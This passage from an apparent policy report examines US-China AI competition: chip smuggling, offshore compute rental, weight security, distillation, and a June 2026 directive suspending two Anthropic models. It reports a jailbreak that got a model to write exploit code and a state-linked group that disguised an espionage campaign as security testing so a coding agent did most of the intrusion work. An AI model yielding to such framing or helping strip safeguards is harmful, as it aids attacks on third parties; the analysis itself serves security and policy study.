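| Smuggling | More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips | SemiAnalysis | Estimate |
| Smuggling | Servers worth at least $510 million, by one company | US indictment | Allegation |
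| Licensed sales | About 600,000 H200s, held up in Hong Kong | Reuters | Press report |

None of these is an official count. The two rental estimates are fairly close, and may differ because the organisations include different things in the total. IFP also put offshore rental at the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026. If that is 24% of the total, Chinese companies have the equivalent of about 4.2 million H100s, of which about 900,000 were smuggled.

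SemiAnalysis measures smuggling in electrical power. An H100 server uses about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would supply nearly 1.2 million chips. The two estimates are therefore similar, although newer chips do more work per watt and some of the power may go to cooling.

Part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is public. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a shipment is going, whereas China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Trade statistics never match exactly, and this category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues argue that many must be AI servers because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. They put the value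 visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more for 2026. The prices are good evidence that AI hardware reached China, but they don't show how much of it was unlicensed. The 1.5-gigawatt total also relies on private sources that outsiders can't check.

In December 2025, a US export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, staff showed the officer dummy servers bearing stickers they had peeled off the real ones, which the company had sent to China. The criminal case is ongoing.

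Megaspeed International, a Singapore firm that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, is also under suspicion. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that it is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The US government has reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The diversion is an allegation, and none of these reports gives a figure for the chips involved.

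Enforcement has been thin for a trade of this size. The United States had eight regional export-control officers worldwide in 2025, only one of them in Southeast Asia. The number is due to reach 20 by the end of 2026, and it could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the money.

Licensed sales have contributed less than the January rule would allow. Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite receiving some licences. China's government, rather than the US government, has kept out the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong by withholding approval, and it has also urged companies to use domestic chips. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so the shipment equals about 60% of IFP's figure for offshore rental.

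### Signs that the controls bite

On an earnings call on 18 November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access to advanced computing power could slow the company's development of a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he added. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres.

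Lenders and suppliers reacted too. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. Damac, a Dubai data-centre operator that supplies Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia one day after the rule took effect. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, according to an analyst at Maybank.

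These reactions show that companies expect the rule to hurt them, but the reactions came within days, before the rule could have delayed any model. Executives may also have reasons to blame Washington for slower growth. Some of the lost capacity could return, since people in the industry expect small operators with only Chinese customers to smuggle their chips into China.

The shortage of domestic chips is stronger evidence, because it existed before the rule. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Huawei has made up for weaker chips by linking 384 of them in its CloudMatrix 384, which rivals a leading Nvidia system on some measures but costs $8 million and uses many more of the scarce chips. The Straits Times' sources expect start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because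 they would have to rent capacity from larger rivals. If controls did not restrict supply, Chinese developers would have little reason to accept such prices and queues.

### What a lost share of compute costs in time

Suppose that Chinese developers' compute would grow fivefold a year and that they lose 24% of it today. They have 76% left. If the remainder keeps growing at the same rate, the time *t*, in years, that they need to get back to where they were follows from

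0.76 × 5*ᵗ* = 1, so *t* = ln(1/0.76) / ln 5 = 0.17.

That is about two months. They then stay two months behind their original path. At a slower growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, making up the loss takes about 3.6 months. The table gives the delay for other losses, and its last column combines IFP's figures for rental and smuggling.

| Growth in compute | Lose 24% | Lose 30% | Lose 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
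| 5 times a year | 2.0 months | 2.7 months | 4.6 months |
| 2.5 times a year | 3.6 months | 4.7 months | 8.1 months |

The growth rates are assumptions. For comparison, Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, or about fourfold a year. IFP had expected Chinese rental abroad to grow 2.8-fold in 2027.

A delay of two to four months is substantial when estimates put the Chinese lag at roughly half a year. But a delay in compute need not delay a developer's next model, because most AI chips run finished models for users instead of training new ones. A company that lost a quarter of its chips could keep its training runs on schedule by offering customers a slower or smaller service. It would lose revenue, and perhaps users, before it lost any capability.

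A lasting cut in the growth rate does more damage because the delay keeps growing. If compute was going to grow by a factor of *g* a year and grows by *h* instead, the delay after *t* years is

*t*(1 − ln *h* / ln *g*).

If a developer's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold, the developer is 5 months behind its original path after one year, 10 months after two and more than 15 after three. Even a cut from 5-fold to 4-fold growth adds 1.7 months of delay each year, so within 15 months it sets the developer back as much as suddenly losing 24% of its computing power.

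Based on IFP's figures, the rental rule looks more like a one-off loss. IFP projected that offshore rental would grow to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. If it had, and all other sources had grown 2.5-fold, rental would have supplied 26% of the total, about the same share as a year earlier. Closing this route would remove about a quarter of Chinese compute at either date without changing how fast the rest grows.

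The growth rate depends more on how many new chips Chinese companies can make, buy or smuggle each year. Limits on lithography machines and HBM directly affect that number, since a factory already at full capacity can't expand without more equipment. Over several years, these limits might slow growth more than the rental rule, unless the shortage leads Chinese suppliers to develop good substitutes.

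### How better algorithms offset the loss

A developer can also get more out of its chips by improving its methods, which is partly why image classifiers became so much cheaper to train. Some advances take little extra compute to discover. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

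Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three (an invented number) each year. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, a developer's effective compute would grow fifteenfold, and losing 24% of its chips would set it back 1.2 months instead of two.

More efficient methods do not cancel out an advantage in chips, because the leader can run the same methods on more hardware. It can also run more experiments to find the next improvement. Knowing a method isn't always enough to replicate a model, either. The first groups to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 had plenty of compute or large grants from groups that did.

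Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier after four years of controls, but efficiency may be only part of the reason. If IFP is right, smuggling and foreign rental together supplied nearly half of their compute in 2026, and some developers may also have copied from American models. Their record so far is therefore a poor guide to how well they would do if the controls held.

Better methods matter most when the aim is to keep others from reaching a fixed level. At the same hypothetical rate, a training run that takes 20,000 H100s today would take about 740 in three years, below the November rule's threshold.

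## Closed weights as a chokepoint

A company that lacks the chips to train a frontier model can still try to use one that someone else has trained. If the weights are closed, it needs the owner's consent or a stolen copy.

### What the owner of a closed model can do

The owner of a closed model can refuse customers and limit what it gives to those it accepts. In June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released two versions of the same underlying model. It offered Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

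Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the limits rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like dangerous hacking work. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past them therefore still reaches only harmless material, but they also sometimes block ordinary debugging. The publisher of an open-weight model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but can't make people keep classifiers running on their own machines.

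The owner can also monitor how people use the model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations by a group that it linked to the Chinese state. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group got Anthropic's coding agent to take part by disguising the attack as security testing, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could see this only because the group used Anthropic's service instead of running an open-weight model on its own hardware. A few of the intrusions succeeded despite the monitoring. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it admits that some customers dislike this.

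When someone finds a weakness in a closed model, the owner can change the service for everyone at once. The owner can also withdraw the model completely, as Anthropic did three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but people who have the old one can keep using it.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a warning about the jailbreak reached the US government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

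At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He ordered the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which is based on a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

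The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that night it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding about a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws.

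The government may have had another reason to act. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* relays a WIRED report that the government acted after learning that Anthropic had let a South Korean telecommunications company use Mythos. The government believed the company had ties to China. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a similar single-source report that a China-linked group had used Mythos and that officials feared the group would copy the model. Anthropic says the government never raised this with it.

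Anthropic later tested eight other models on the Amazon researchers' exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same code. If this result is right, shutting off Fable 5 did not keep this capability from anyone. But Anthropic was testing a claim made against it, and the test covered only what the Amazon researchers had found, not what a better jailbreak might reveal. The test also did not address concerns about who was using Mythos 5.

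On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*). The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

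The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, and staff and computing power for joint research. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while foreign partners had to wait for further approval.

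### Whether using a model is an export

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which is why the order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

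BIS had not previously used such a letter to control access to a running model. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might have meant to control. The weights fit export law best, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected foreign employees. The model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use hacking tools. The broadest possibility, which Anthropic's description of the order suggests, is that any foreign use of the model counts as an export.

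That last reading conflicts with BIS's earlier advice. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a Mondaq article by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user received no technology or source code. The same conflict arose in November over rented chips.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require licences where an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for that concern. It is harder to see how a risk of diversion to China justifies a licence requirement for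 a user in France.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that the government had exceeded its authority. But the government may not always need an order. On 26 June another developer, reportedly OpenAI, released its newest models only to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. Hoefer worries that a series of such decisions could come to work like a rule without any public debate.

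### How allies reacted

The leaders of the G7 met in Évian-les-Bains, France, a few days after the shutdown. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes the allies as unsettled. They had lost a security tool as well as a consumer product. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in critical systems, including energy, water and health networks.

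French President Emmanuel Macron called the American approach strictly nationalist, and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz asked for close coordination, as Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* reports. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted democracies to have unrestricted access so they could protect their infrastructure. Several delegations discussed an exemption for trusted partners, but the summit ended without an agreement.

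Macron also warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could switch off their products overnight. Customers who fear a cutoff have a reason to look for other suppliers.

*The Anthropic episode*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order was probably not aimed at Europe. In its view, officials wanted to deal with a safety problem, and export control was the only legal tool immediately available. The models were as unavailable in the United States as in France. This explains 12 June reasonably well but the following weeks less well, because American organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones did. A water company that loses its security tool is equally exposed whatever the motive.

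The shutdown also stopped defenders from using Mythos 5 to find flaws. Authorised users lost at least two weeks of work with it, while attackers who had no access were unaffected. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks ended up hurting defenders. More than 120 specialists wrote an open letter against the order.

### Knowing who the customer is

Even without an emergency order, American developers restrict service to China, but a Chinese company can buy access through a subsidiary in another country. In the summer of 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, all three parent companies are on a US Defense Department list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. The list restricts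 the department's purchasing but does not forbid American companies from selling to listed firms. Export law did not restrict the subsidiaries' use of AI services either, so the reported sales were legal.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips addresses this problem with a test based on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. A developer selling access to a model has to decide for itself how far to trace a customer's ownership. Google allows service in Singapore and Hong Kong if customers obey its terms, which forbid distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections, and it suspended users connected to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation. Anthropic limits access in China and Hong Kong and has reportedly acted against Chinese groups working through Singapore subsidiaries.

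Checking the name on the contract may not show who uses the model. The customer may resell access or build the model into another product, in which case the developer sees only the customer's account. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that a company's internal tools can send requests to a model automatically on behalf of foreign employees or contractors who never log in.

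The Atlantic Council compares the problem to the spyware trade, where sellers have set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid export controls. It recommends that resellers and business customers disclose their ultimate owners. The comparison is imperfect because in AI the buyers use subsidiaries, while the sellers remain within reach of American law, which makes enforcement easier in one respect. If OpenAI learns that a customer is a front, it can close the account the same day, and the customer keeps only the answers it has already received. OpenAI could not cut off someone running a stolen copy of the weights.

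### How well laboratories protect their weights

The most widely used scale for the security of weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees, and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop. The table gives their rough illustrations of what each attacker can spend on one operation.

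| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking group, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
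| SL5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Besides having more people and money, attackers from SL4 upwards may have a state's legal powers and its ability to intercept communications. Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could yet protect a frontier model at SL5, and that developers would need years and help from national security agencies to do so.

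On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. If so, they could probably stop most criminals but not a leading state that made a serious effort. According to Reuters' account in Daily Sabah, the claim came from two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it, and neither company immediately responded. The rating measures how hard a theft would be, not how likely anyone is to attempt one.

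A developer's level can also fall when attackers improve, even if its own security stays the same. In the same week, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it said in a joint statement with other officials that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Developers use encryption to protect stored weights, so a thief who could break it would face fewer obstacles.

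### Known leaks

The best-known leaks involve models well below the frontier. In October 2022, someone broke into the systems of NovelAI, an American company, and its image-generating models spread online. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model.

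Meta and Mistral lost control of their weights after giving copies to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well either company protected its own servers. But they show that each authorised copy increases the number of people who could leak the weights. The accounts of the June dispute concern access to the Mythos 5 service, and none alleges that anyone took the model's weights.

The absence of public cases is weak evidence that states have not stolen frontier weights, because copying leaves the original in place and an intelligence service would have good reason to keep quiet about a success. It is better evidence about criminals and activists, who tend to sell or publish what they take.

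### Slowing a theft by limiting outgoing data

Because weights are large, a developer can make them slow to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to do this. If a model has *N* parameters (its weights), each stored in *b* bits, and the connection carries *R* bits a second, a full copy takes

*T = Nb/R*.

Closed developers don't usually publish the size of their models, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, a compact format, and 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits.

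| Outgoing connection | 1.4 TB (4 bits) | 5.6 TB (16 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 3.1 hours | 12.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 31 hours | 5.2 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 13 days | 52 days |

At the fastest rate, a thief could finish the transfer overnight, before staff arrived, but at the slowest, the security team would have about two weeks to notice even the smaller file being transferred.

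The limit need not inconvenience customers much, because text files are small. An answer of about 800 words takes up roughly 5 kilobytes, so a connection of 10 megabits a second can carry 250 of them every second. But a service that sends 100,000 such answers a second needs 4 gigabits a second, and if the developer only capped total traffic at that level, an attacker could copy out the whole 1.4-terabyte file in 47 minutes. It is better to set low limits on each group of machines that holds the weights and to monitor their combined output.

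Such limits give the developer time but do not stop a theft that nobody notices. They also don't stop someone inside the building from carrying the weights out, since 1.4 terabytes fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards. The developer also has to make exceptions whenever it moves a model to a new data centre. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which adds more places that need protection.

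### What a thief would get

The full-copy test assumes that a rival gets all of the leader's files, but a thief who took only the weights would still have a working model. If the model were Fable 5, the thief would also avoid most of its safeguards, because the classifiers are separate systems. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so stealing Fable 5 could give the thief something close to Mythos 5, the more dangerous product. Further training could remove many of the remaining refusals.

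The thief would need few chips to run the stolen model. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1.4-terabyte model needs at least 18 of them to hold the weights, and more for working memory. Serving millions of customers would take far more, so stolen weights are more immediately useful to an intelligence agency than to a company that wants to take over the leader's market.

A thief also lacks the leader's next model. By the earlier calculation, a rival that steals a model and then improves at half the leader's rate is six months behind again after a year. The thief also doesn't receive the leader's safeguard updates or its help when something goes wrong. A business might hesitate to depend on such a product, and openly selling it would expose the seller to lawsuits and sanctions.

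A closed-weight model on its own is thus a chokepoint, not a soft moat. If someone steals the weights, the leader may restore its lead with newer models, but it can't take back the capability the thief has gained.

The loss is permanent because the thief can copy the weights and the owner can't trace every copy. A company can change a stolen password, but retraining or withdrawing a model doesn't disable the stolen copies. Defenders can only repair the software flaws that the model might exploit. A state that steals weights for its own use has reason to guard them, but it may guard them less well than the original owner did, so they could be stolen again or leaked. Once someone publishes them, anyone with enough chips can run the model.

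### The cost of stronger security

Money is probably less of a constraint on protecting weights than specialists' time. The Straits Times put Anthropic's latest valuation at over $900 billion in June 2026. A hypothetical security budget of $500 million a year would be less than 0.06% of that. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards against misuse, presumably taking them off other work. Protecting weights draws on the same limited supply of engineers.

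Security also slows research. Developers can keep weights on fewer machines, require two people to approve sensitive actions and let researchers see only what their own project needs. But someone investigating why a model behaves strangely may need direct access to its weights, and people who can't see one another's results may repeat the same mistakes. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, the army wanted strict separation between teams. The director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium anyway because he thought the work needed open discussion. That openness carried a risk, because one of the laboratory's scientists, Klaus Fuchs, was passing its secrets to the Soviet Union.

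Excluding foreign employees would be an especially harmful precaution. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government, and would make it hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen by 89% since 2017.

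Outside scrutiny also conflicts with secrecy. On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. Evaluators may be able to do much of their work without handling the weights, but each additional person with deep access needs vetting.

A rough calculation shows when slower research is worth it to a leader that cares only about its lead. If security slows research by a fraction *s*, it costs 12*s* months of progress a year. If it reduces the yearly chance of theft from *p* to *q*, and a theft would wipe out a lead of *L* months, it saves an average of (*p* − *q*)*L* months. The leader breaks even when

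12*s* = (*p* − *q*)*L*.

If better security cuts the chance of theft from 40% to 10% a year, it saves a company with a four-month lead an expected 1.2 months of that lead each year, which justifies slowing research by up to 10%. With a twelve-month lead, the same protection would justify a slowdown of up to 30%. The probabilities are invented, and the formula treats every theft as a permanent loss of the lead, although a faster leader would gradually rebuild it. Still, the calculation suggests why companies only a few months ahead may be reluctant to accept security that slows research.

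If tighter security slows research, that is less of a drawback when the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from others, because it also delays the point at which there is anything to steal. Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the developer, such as the owners of computers it helps to attack. A developer that weighs only its own lead will therefore tend to choose weaker security than those people would want.

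## Copying a model from its answers

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's answers, lets a rival copy some of a closed model's skills without access to its weights. Rate limits on outgoing data and guards on the servers do little to prevent it, because the owner sells the model's answers.

### From prompts to a trained student

The student's developer first chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and prepares thousands of prompts that call for it. It sends them to the teacher, stores the answers, and filters out duplicates and mistakes. Software can compare a mathematical result with a known solution, or run a program to see whether it works, but it can't check a legal opinion as easily. Finally, the developer trains the student to give the remaining answers in response to the matching prompts. The student has normally already been pre-trained, so distillation doesn't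 save its developer that cost.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, some of which openly describe the procedure. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

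Besides supplying answers, a teacher can clean a developer's data and grade the student. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes developers using a stronger model for both. The grading happens during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good solutions. The grader must be very capable to judge whether a student has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking anything.

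### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position *t* it gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the answer so far, and then picks one. Call the teacher's probabilities *pₜ(v)* and the student's *qₜ(v)*. A developer who can see all the teacher's probabilities trains the student to minimise

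*L*₁ = Σₜ Σᵥ *pₜ(v)* log(*pₜ(v)* / *qₜ(v)*).

This sum is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, and it grows as the difference between them increases. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the word "distillation" to this method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015.

A developer who sees only the finished text knows which token *yₜ* the teacher picked at each position. It minimises

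*L*₂ = −Σₜ log *qₜ(yₜ)*,

which is smallest when the student gives a high probability to every token the teacher wrote. If the developer samples answers without filtering them, *L*₂ is on average equal to *L*₁ plus an amount that depends only on the teacher. Both methods therefore push the student in the same direction, but text carries much less information per answer.

Suppose that after the word "Prices" the teacher gives "rose" a probability of 70%, "grew" 20% and "jumped" 10%. A developer who can see the full probabilities gets all three figures at once. If the developer sees only answers, each showing a single word such as "rose", it would take about 900 samples at that position to estimate the 10% to within roughly one percentage point.

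Outsiders usually have only the text because the owner of a closed model decides what its API returns. Even with the probabilities, they might find that the two models divide text into different tokens. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the AI group Nous Research, notes that this limits which teachers and students a developer can pair, though researchers have found ways of translating between vocabularies. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 can compute all its probabilities, which makes it technically easier to distil than a closed model such as Claude.

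### When distillation breaks the rules

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models, and the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory, used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, therefore distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation.

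Adversarial distillation uses the same technique as ordinary distillation, but without the developer's permission. Anthropic forbids customers to train competing systems on Claude's answers without its consent, and OpenAI has a similar rule with some exceptions. Toner (2026) points out in written testimony to the US Senate that a customer who ignores such terms breaches the contract. CNAS defines adversarial distillation more narrowly, as unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or a company under that adversary's jurisdiction. An American start-up that copied Claude through fake accounts would fall outside this definition, although it would still breach Anthropic's terms.

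The law gives American developers little help against distillation. An intellectual-property specialist told the Chinese business magazine Caixin (*AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026) that neither American nor Chinese law has a usable definition of distillation, and that US companies had therefore chosen lobbying over lawsuits. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation either. But CNAS believes that using fraudulent credentials to get access may already violate American laws on wire fraud and computer misuse.

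American companies also disagree about how far new rules should go. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. The signatories asked policymakers to use targeted measures against unlawful extraction and to leave ordinary distillation alone. They have commercial reasons to want this. Nvidia sells chips to companies that build on open models, and Hugging Face distributes those models. Meta released its open-weight Muse Glimmer on 10 August and emphasised that it had used distillation throughout training.

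### The allegations and the replies

Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter to senators dated 10 June, accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more between 22 April and 5 June.

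| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, puts the total at at least 44.8 million in its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The rows add up to 45.35 million, apparently because Anthropic rounded its February total down to 16 million. SCSP acknowledges that nobody has independently verified these counts.

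Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment details and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the underlying records. Other developers have made similar claims. Lawfare cites a campaign of 100,000 queries against Google's Gemini, and Just Security describes OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect its models' answers through disguised third-party routes. A US House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek "highly likely" used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create R1, according to Mahmood (2026).

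The US government adopted the accusation on 8 September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the "core" of their development strategy.

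China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusation was baseless. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and accused American firms of extensively distilling Chinese models, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry referred to American companies' own reports on their models without naming the companies or the reports. If true, the counter-charge would undermine any argument that distillation is theft in itself, though it may describe different conduct, since a firm that downloads an open-weight Chinese model needs no false identity to distil it.

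AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory. Chinese officials have been less dismissive in private. Reuters reports that at meetings in Chengdu in July they told American counterparts they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they promised nothing specific. Chinese developers have also asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

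### How well the advisory stands up

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 that January, so GPT-5 cannot have helped to train it. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, or may have merged several years of activity into one list. Either way, the list is poor evidence about how DeepSeek made the original R1.

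The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. No one needs a fake account to learn from its answers, and the agencies do not explain why they include it in a description of malicious distillation.

Their claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 could be true, but the timing is tight. Fable 5 was available for only three days in June and then again from 1 July, the month in which Kimi K3 appeared. That left too little time to pre-train a model of Kimi K3's size on Fable 5's answers, but perhaps enough for a late round of fine-tuning. At the rate of Alibaba's alleged campaign, which averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot could have collected 1.9 million answers in the three days in June.

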